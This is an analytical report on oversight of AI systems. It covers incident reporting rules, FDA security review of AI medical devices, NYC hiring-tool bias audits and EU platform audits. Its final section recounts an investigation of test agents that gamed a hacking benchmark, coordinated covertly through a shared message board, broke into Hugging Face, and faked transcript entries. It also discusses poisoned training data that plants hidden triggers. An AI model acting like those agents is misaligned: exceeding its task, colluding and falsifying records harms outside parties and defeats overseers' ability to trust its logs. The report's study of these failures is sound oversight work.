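The trigger for reporting incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a similar break-in might not be reportable. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must report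 the theft of weights within five days whether or not anyone is hurt.

Yearly audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, and an auditor can check the procedures for the whole year by looking at a large enough sample of releases. If a company made 50 updates in a year and skipped a required assessment for five of them, an auditor who checked ten at random would miss all five about 31% of the time. Checking 20 would reduce that to about 7%.

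Assessments can happen more than once a year. Desai describes a new commercial service from the American accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC, which combines a conventional security audit with technical tests of AI agents and repeats the tests every quarter. A frontier developer could adopt a similar schedule without a change in the law. It could keep the yearly audit for governance and have the auditor check each major release within a few weeks, starting from the transparency report that the developer must publish anyway.

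## AI medical devices: security evidence reviewed by the US Food and Drug Administration

Software that looks for disease in X-rays is a medical device under US law, and its manufacturer generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Since March 29, 2023, manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet have also had to give the agency evidence of the devices' security. Unlike the federal tests of frontier models, this review is compulsory, and a device that fails it can't be sold. For AI that changes after approval, the FDA can authorise some of the changes in advance.

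### Devices that can connect to the internet

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to "cyber devices". These are devices that can connect to the internet, include software that the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised, and have features that could be vulnerable to cyberattack.

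The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly. Its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), includes devices with Bluetooth or a USB port, even if the manufacturer never intended them to go online. An AI tool that receives X-rays over a hospital network clearly qualifies. Attacks on hospitals have already disrupted care. In 2020, for example, a ransomware attack forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere.

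The duty begins when a manufacturer applies to sell a device. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. Section 524B covers all three routes. It doesn't apply to a device already on sale in March 2023 until the manufacturer applies to change it, so hospitals may keep using less secure equipment for years. The FDA can still act against such a device under its general safety powers.

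### What the manufacturer submits

The section requires a plan for handling flaws found after sale, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, patches, and a list of software components. The guidance describes the evidence the FDA would like to see, but it isn't binding, and a manufacturer can offer something else that satisfies the Act.

| Evidence | What it contains | Illustration for an X-ray tool |
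|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The ways an attacker could reach the device, and the defence against each | Someone on the hospital network alters an image before the tool reads it |
| Software bill of materials | Every component, including open-source ones, with its support status and known flaws | A free library for opening image files has a known flaw |
| Vulnerability and penetration tests | Results of scans, malformed inputs and attempts to break in | Testers send corrupted images and try to guess the service password |
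| Management plan | Who watches for new flaws, how they disclose them and how quickly they send out patches | A named team checks public lists of flaws every week |

The threat model should start from pessimistic assumptions, for example that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. Manufacturers should also consider attacks that could harm many patients at once. If an attack restarted every bedside monitor on a ward together, there might not be enough nurses to watch every patient.

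The FDA asks how easily someone could exploit each weakness rather than relying on estimates of how likely an attack is, because past incidents are a poor guide to what an attacker will try next. A fault that appears in one scan out of 10,000 may be tolerable as an accident, but an attacker who learns what causes it can make it happen on every scan.

A penetration test report should state the testers' expertise and independence, the test's scope and length, the methods used and the findings. If an outside firm did the testing, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report and explain why any problems remain unfixed. A reviewer can then tell whether a clean result came from two days of testing by the company's own staff or a month of testing by outsiders. Such disclosure makes selective reporting harder, although a manufacturer could still withhold a test that went badly.

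The Act requires manufacturers to patch critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. They can patch other unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle, which they must justify. Neither the Act nor the guidance sets a number of days, but the FDA recommends that manufacturers record what share of flaws they have patched, how long each patch took to produce, and how long it took to reach the devices in use. Manufacturers should include these figures in later applications when they have them. The time to reach devices matters because a device remains vulnerable until the patch is installed.

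Hospitals should get the component list too, in a machine-readable format, along with the expected end date for security support. When researchers announce a flaw in a common component, a hospital can then use the list to check which of its devices contain it. By comparison, users of a filed Chinese chatbot see little more than its name and filing number.

### Poisoned data and drifting performance

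The FDA's cybersecurity guidance applies to AI devices but was written for software in general. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance specifically on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The topics it adds include data poisoning, which the EU's AI Act also lists as a threat, and performance drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as patients, scanners or medical practice change. Drift can happen without an attacker or any change to the software. The draft's appendices include a sample model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well it performs.

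The document was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

The cybersecurity guidance deals less well with retraining. It lists a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect security if the software's architecture, structure and connections stay the same, and it asks for less evidence about such changes. That is sensible when an engineer corrects a formula, but retraining also changes an algorithm, and a model trained on poisoned data can acquire a hidden trigger without any change to the software's components or connections. A careful manufacturer would treat new training data much like a new software component, recording where it came from and checking it before use.

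### Who reviews the evidence

FDA staff base their decision mainly on the manufacturer's documents and test reports. They can ask for more data and refuse the application if the data is inadequate. The guidance gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer couldn't supply adequate data, the FDA would probably find that the software was not equivalent to its predicate, the older product it is compared with. A manufacturer therefore can't defend weak security by showing that the predicate was just as weak.

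In a 510(k) review, however, FDA staff see the documents that the manufacturer's process produced. They don't judge whether the manufacturer complies with the FDA's quality system rules, which govern how a company designs, tests and corrects its devices. It would take an inspection to find out whether employees follow the company's process day to day.

Accredited third parties can do the first review of some devices, but not the riskiest ones. Under section 523 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, an accredited organisation examines a 510(k) application and sends the FDA a recommendation, and the agency then has 30 days to decide. The organisation must be independent of device manufacturers, but the applicant chooses and pays it, as a frontier developer does with its auditor in Illinois. Unlike Illinois, the FDA accredits the reviewer and can reject its recommendation.

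### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it significantly changes a device. If a company needed one every time it retrained an AI model, it would either file applications constantly or, more likely, leave an outdated model in use.

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The EU has a similar rule on changes planned in advance, but under internal control nobody outside the company approves the plan.

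A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, sets out:

- **The planned modifications.** The manufacturer describes each change specifically enough for a reviewer to judge it. "Improve the model" would not do.
- **The protocol.** This covers how the company will develop, validate and introduce each change, including the data it will use, the tests and the pass marks.
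- **The impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

Manufacturers can use a plan on any of the three main routes to market. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. The main limit is the device's intended use, since manufacturers cannot use a plan to turn a device into a different product.

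### Retraining a chest X-ray tool

Imagine a tool that looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list. The manufacturer has an authorised plan to retrain the model twice a year on images from more hospitals. Its protocol sets aside a test set, which nobody may use for training, with 500 X-rays of confirmed collapsed lungs. The company may release a new version only if the lower end of the 95% margin around its detection rate is at least 90%. (These figures are illustrative, and a real plan would also limit false alarms.)

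The company retrains the model on images from another brand of scanner, as the plan allows. The new version finds 470 of the 500 collapsed lungs, or 94%. The margin of error is about 2.1 points, so the lower end of the range is 91.9%, and the company can release the new version without asking the FDA. If the new version had found 460, or 92%, the lower end would have been about 89.6%, and the company would have had to keep the old version.

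Next, the company wants to sell the tool for use on children. The FDA authorised it for adults, and the plan covers only new sources of adult images. The company therefore needs to file a new submission, even if the model is just as accurate on children.

The FDA's approval of a plan is only as useful as the tests in the plan's protocol. Suppose 50 of the 500 X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. A retrained model might find 423 of the other 450 collapsed lungs but only 40 of these 50. It would then have found 463 in total, or 92.6%, with the lower end of the confidence interval at about 90.3%. The model would pass despite missing one in five collapsed lungs among some of the sickest patients. A separate minimum detection rate for portable machines would prevent this, though the test set would need more than 50 such images to measure that rate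 precisely.

Poisoned training data could also go undetected. An attacker at one of the hospitals might add a small mark to X-rays of collapsed lungs and label them healthy, so that the model learns to miss a collapsed lung whenever the mark is present. None of the 500 test images has the mark, so the model could still score 94%. Because the change is within the plan, no FDA reviewer would examine the new training data before release. The agency should address this risk when it reviews the plan, by requiring checks of where images come from and who labelled them.

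### Authorisations, recalls and missing evidence

The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices by August 2026, most of them not generative, according to MedTech Dive. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI/ML SaMD Guidance*, a vendor's guide that relies on a press report, puts the number at over 1,350 by early 2026, about double the number in 2022. If that is right, the agency has authorised very roughly 200 a year since 2022. A government can therefore review many AI products before sale, at least when each has a narrow purpose.

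*Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, or about 43%. Some of these manufacturers may have given the FDA data that they never published, but a hospital that hasn't seen the data can't use it to choose between products.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices, of which 60 (about 6%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. So many early recalls suggest that better testing before sale would have caught some of the faults, although a recall can also be a sign that monitoring works. Both studies are mainly about clinical performance,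 so they can't show whether section 524B has made devices harder to attack.

### From X-rays to chatbots

Most of the security evidence would suit a general-purpose chatbot with few changes, and the provider could produce it without knowing what users will ask. The component list would name the underlying model and its version, the filters and the connected tools, and the threat model would include prompt injection. Penetration test reports could disclose the same details about the testers, and the provider could commit to a patching schedule. A change plan could cover routine updates, such as a new filter, and specify tests that each version must pass.

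Performance is much harder to measure for a chatbot than for the X-ray tool. The X-ray tool receives one kind of image, and doctors can establish whether each lung had collapsed. Users may ask a chatbot about anything, and often there is no single correct answer. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has said generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

Change plans also depend on the product having a narrow intended use. Selling the X-ray tool for children was plainly outside its plan because the FDA had authorised it for adults. A chatbot that already answers questions about medicine, law and cooking has no comparable boundary. A regulator would have to define one another way, for example by requiring a new review when a chatbot gains the ability to send email or run code, or when its score on a test of dangerous capabilities passes a set level.

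The FDA is considering how to review generative AI that has a medical purpose. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a change of policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the agency modelled its approach on medical training. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then more realistic trials, such as running in a hospital with its answers hidden from the staff treating patients. The evidence required would increase with the device's independence and the harm a wrong answer could do.

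Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas for the standard tests. One is whether the device keeps to its purpose under prompt injection and emotional manipulation. A device that refuses too much would also fail. The FDA would test the finished product, not just the underlying model. This is a good principle for chatbots too, because a provider's instructions and filters can change a model's behaviour considerably.

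Lenz objects that manufacturers are supposed to derive pass marks from a device's design requirements, but the paper doesn't explain how to write such requirements for a device whose answers vary. The FDA has so far avoided the hardest version of this problem, a general-purpose chatbot with no underlying fixed protocol. In UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, a language model talks to the patient but, by Innolitics' account, a fixed protocol works underneath.

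Many generative devices will also run on another company's model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the underlying model can determine what a device refuses to answer, while the device's manufacturer may have little access to information about the model. The model's developer might also change it without the manufacturer's agreement. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for controlling changes range from keeping internal records to getting FDA authorisation first. Model developers could also send the agency confidential files for manufacturers to refer to. This would be voluntary, and a developer that earns little from medicine has little reason to take part. Manufacturers can protect themselves better with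 contracts that fix the model version and require advance notice of changes.

The paper's most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model in one group of patients and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. The firm helps manufacturers get such devices cleared, so it would benefit from an easier route to market. Lenz says the FDA has suggested a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

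Some errors are too rare to find before sale. If a device makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 500 conversations has about a 61% chance of missing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Monitoring 100,000 real conversations would probably reveal the problem, but around 100 patients would have received dangerous advice. Relying on monitoring after sale is easier to defend when a clinician checks each answer before anyone acts on it. For a chatbot that people use alone at home, the FDA would have good reason to demand stronger evidence before sale, because the patient may be the only person who sees the mistake and may not recognise it.

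## Audit laws already in operation: New York City hiring tools and large online platforms in the EU

Two laws have required outside audits of software long enough for researchers and officials to see how the auditors behave, what evidence they get and whether anyone enforces the duty. New York City's law has applied to hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's has produced yearly reports on the largest online platforms since 2024. The New York audits cover racial and sex bias, and the EU audits cover how platforms handle harms such as illegal content and risks to children. Neither law is about security, but both are useful here because audited companies pay for their own audits, as frontier developers will in Illinois from 2028.

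### New York's bias audit

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or screens candidates for a job or promotion. According to the text quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may use such software only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. The result is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 120 of 400 men (30%) and 72 of 300 women (24%), the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

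American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit under older discrimination laws. Illinois regulates the outcome more directly. Its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

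The calculation is simple, but it depends heavily on which applicants the auditor counts together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance lets a software vendor supply data from several employers, and that the city's worked example appears to merge all of it. This invented example shows what merging can hide:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
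|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 120 of 200 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Engineering | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 180 of 500 (36%) | 165 of 500 (33%) | 0.92 |

The tool scores below 0.8 for each job, but the merged figure is comfortably above 0.8 because more women applied for the job that was easier to get. An auditor who follows the guidance exactly could therefore miss the problem.

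### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no such software, and others may have concluded that the law does not cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 30 CVs, the employer can argue that the recruiter makes the decision and that the ranking is just one factor. The employer does not have to disclose this conclusion to anyone. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the result, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot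 tell whether the employer needed one.

The same discretion may also skew which audits are published. Nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may really produce results that even across groups, but an employer with a bad result also has good reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law never applied to it.

The city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to file a short yearly statement saying whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims the law does not apply to it, explaining why. Officials could then check a sample of the claims. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for providers that claim an exemption from its high-risk category, but that rule is too new to have shown results.

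### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective".

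The department had found one instance of non-compliance among 32 companies, whereas the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential instances among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company can account for several instances, and the 17 had not been proved to be violations. Even so, the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

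The department also relied on complaints and received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three reached the right place (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*). Better call handling would help only a little, because rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them. The department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). An employer that ignored the law completely was therefore harder to catch than one that published a flawed audit.

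DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the 13 recommendations. Law firms and compliance vendors predicted much tougher enforcement in 2026, but they also sell compliance help.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and children. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit of its compliance at least once a year, as Google (2025) explains in its response to its audit.

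The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which means having enough evidence to state that the company complied, not just that the auditor noticed nothing wrong. FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), described this as a level of comfort "short of a guarantee".

The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For any rating below "positive", the auditor must include recommendations and a timetable, according to the text of Article 37 in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). One negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. The company must publish the audit and its response to the recommendations, with redactions where necessary.

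In the 2025 round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. The overall opinion conveys very little, because a single failed duty makes it negative, whether the company forgot to publish one figure or failed to protect children. A platform with 75 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have only about a 1% chance of avoiding a negative opinion (0.94⁷⁵).

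The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. Between 2024 and 2025, the negative share fell from 11% to 6%, and the positive share rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms itself, calls this a steady improvement, and some of it probably is. But the three shares add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If so, the figures improve when an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with no conclusion, even if the platform has changed nothing.

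Auditors were toughest on duties they could check against records. For example, when someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them its decision and how to challenge it. The share of conclusions on this duty that were negative rose from 15% to 43%. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, only 9% of conclusions were negative, and auditors withheld a conclusion in another 17% of cases.

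The third round was still coming out in early December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks. FTI rejected the argument, but an auditor can only recommend a change. Under the Act, only the Commission can fine a platform of this size, by up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

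### Where auditors and the Commission looked at the same thing

The Commission has investigated several audited companies, which gives a rough check on the auditors' work.

| Company and subject | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| X, deceptive design | 2024: inadequate controls; 2025: no conclusion | Breach, December 2025 |
| X, public archive of advertisements | 2024: compliant, but hard to search; 2025: no conclusion | Breach, December 2025 |
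| AliExpress, assessing and reducing risks | 2024: no conclusion | Breach, July 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram, assessing and reducing risks | 2024: no conclusion | Preliminary finding of a breach over scam advertisements, December 2026 |

In its report, published as X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI found that X met the duty to keep a public archive of advertisements, although the archive's search function might be impractical for users. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it judged the archive insufficiently transparent and unreliably accessible, as Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. FTI treated the difficulty of using the archive as room for improvement, while the Commission treated it as a violation. They reached the same result on deceptive design but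 looked at different evidence. FTI criticised X's procedures for spotting manipulative features, and the Commission condemned one feature, the paid blue checkmark.

Auditors more often withhold a conclusion than openly disagree with the Commission. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, traces this to guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. The guidance advises auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion on any duty the Commission is already investigating. The stated reason is that the Commission may have relevant evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them.

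The first reason is weak because an auditor always works with incomplete evidence, and can state what it examined and leave the Commission to reach its own view. FTI did this in 2024, when X was already under investigation, and was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired another auditor, BDO, for the next round. BDO's report, *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), covers 75 duties. BDO gave positive conclusions on 51, some with comments. For another 14, no relevant event had occurred, so it assessed only the design of X's procedures. It withheld conclusions on the remaining ten, which included deceptive design, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. A few months later, the Commission fined X over those three subjects.

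The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over failures in assessing and reducing the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Earlier in 2026, it fined Temu, another marketplace, €200 million. Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025, although KPMG lists it among the companies that had to publish one.

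### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Digital Services Act has stricter rules on independence than Illinois. An auditor cannot sell the company other services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and can audit the same company for at most ten years. Its fee cannot depend on the result. These rules did not stop X from replacing a critical auditor with a member of an association whose guidance favoured silence. Pornhub kept its auditor, FTI, after a bad result, so critical auditors don't always lose the client, but all auditors know they can.

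A modest remedy would be to require a company that changes auditors to explain why, and to let the old auditor respond in public. A stronger one would be to take the choice of auditor away from the company. The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories also polluted less.

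The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. Chimney smoke also has a measurable concentration and a legal limit, so a second tester can expose a false reading. New York City could similarly check a reported impact ratio by recalculating it from the same records. A second auditor couldn't expose a false finding about a platform's effect on elections this way, because two honest auditors might well disagree about that effect.

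### Whose criteria, and whose data

According to BDO's report, X is responsible for interpreting the Act and developing benchmarks "as needed", so the audit has the same weakness as an Illinois audit that measures a developer against its own framework. Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether a company had documented a risk assessment procedure and linked each risk to a countermeasure.

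A platform must reassess its risks before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when this duty applies, but did not say where the threshold should be, so a company could follow the recommendation by writing a policy that almost never requires reassessment.

Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing their own criteria, and some evidence suggests that companies respond. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users to state their age is no longer enough. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared their practices with these guidelines in 2026, which they had not done the year before. Snapchat expanded its assessment to include the risk of criminals recruiting children. The reports have changed, but nobody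 has yet shown that children are safer. Exact criteria are easy to apply, but, as with New York's formula, companies can easily satisfy them without finding the problem.

Auditors also depend on what the company gives them. FTI reported that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege limited the evidence it could collect in some areas. FTI could not establish whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and fairly. In New York, the employer or vendor supplies the selection data, and the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software for these audits and list data reliability among the main difficulties they met (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

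One proposed remedy is to record evidence as the tool runs. *Pramana* (2026) describes a system that would store each claim the software made about a candidate, along with its source, so an auditor would not have to reconstruct the scores from logs. The system is still a design, and the company would run it, so an outside check would be more independent. New EU rules let approved researchers request internal platform data, and Compact, in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, expects these rules to affect audits from the 2025–2026 round. If a researcher's results contradict a clean audit, the Commission can use them to decide what to investigate.

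### A small pool of auditors

Three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 platform audits. With so few firms, a shared practice quickly becomes the norm. This is how four platforms received no conclusions on systemic risk in the first round, when their auditors followed one association's guidance. Demand for audits is still growing, and in August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore need a yearly audit of how it assesses ChatGPT's systemic risks, under a law written with social networks and marketplaces in mind.

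In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government set out a plan to increase the number and quality of AI assessors. It estimated that the British AI assurance industry was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. To help make assurance a profession, a consortium would draft a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need and terms for access to companies' information. Certification or registration of individual assessors could follow. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. That government left office in 2026, so the plan now depends on its successor.

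Certification should help employers choose competent auditors, since a small employer in New York has no easy way to tell whether a bias auditor is skilled. Certification would do much less to make auditors independent. The firms that withheld conclusions on Facebook, TikTok and X belong to a profession that already has exams, codes of ethics and international standards. They had the skills to reach conclusions, but they also had an interest in keeping their clients and avoiding lawsuits.

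## What an outside assessor can establish, and what it needs to see

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and what they couldn't look into because OpenAI limited the investigation's scope.

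### The break-in

Starting July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark, to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent must break into a piece of test software through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to break in.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. They divided up the work, and some ruined their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

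The agents already knew how to produce the answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of them attacked another company to get around that check, which OpenAI had never built.

### What METR asked and what it saw

METR sent two staff members and hired a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed.

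METR was originally due to spend two days on site. It started with about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of intrusion, so METR could use them to study how the attackers worked but not to count the agents that had stayed out of the attack. After METR reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. Some transcripts were in both sets, so METR had about 1,300 in total.

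METR also checked whether its transcripts were missing anything important. It picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this it concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although many lacked small pieces.

The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself, and it couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

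### What METR found

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the information to help the whole group.

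The agents also tried to falsify the records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out a better forgery that it had missed. Anyone who plans to rely on an agent's logs should therefore make sure that the company stores a copy where the agent can't reach it.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make an attack sound more innocent than it was. METR couldn't rule out that the model was deliberately deceiving it, since the same model had taken part in the attack. Checking the results with another company's model would have helped, but OpenAI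 would have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

### What METR could not conclude

The agreement excluded several of the questions that matter most for preventing another break-in. METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. METR also did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

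The public has only OpenAI's account of what happened in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company found that it may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward. A company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing finding, so it is probably true. But an outside assessor would need the training records to judge how often this happened and whether OpenAI has stopped it.

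OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100. To protect itself, METR kept the right to describe the terms of its access. It also stated at the top of the report that, apart from marked exceptions, OpenAI had not removed anything important without the text mentioning it.

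METR's need for future access created a subtler pressure. The investigators write that they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators don't face this problem because they don't need an invitation from the airline. Before its visit, according to The Decoder, METR had proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

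### What each kind of access reveals

The July incident shows what an assessor gains from each kind of access:

| Access | What it can reveal | In the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | How a released product behaves with its safeguards on | Nothing about the main model, which the public never had |
| Deeper model access | What a model can do without its filters, and how it reasons | METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol without its hacking filters, but not the main model |
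| Internal records | What happened, in what order, and whether it matched the company's account | The messages and transcripts revealed the cooperation and the motive |
| Interviews | How to read the records, and what lies outside them | Researchers said the models had been improvising message boards since at least May |

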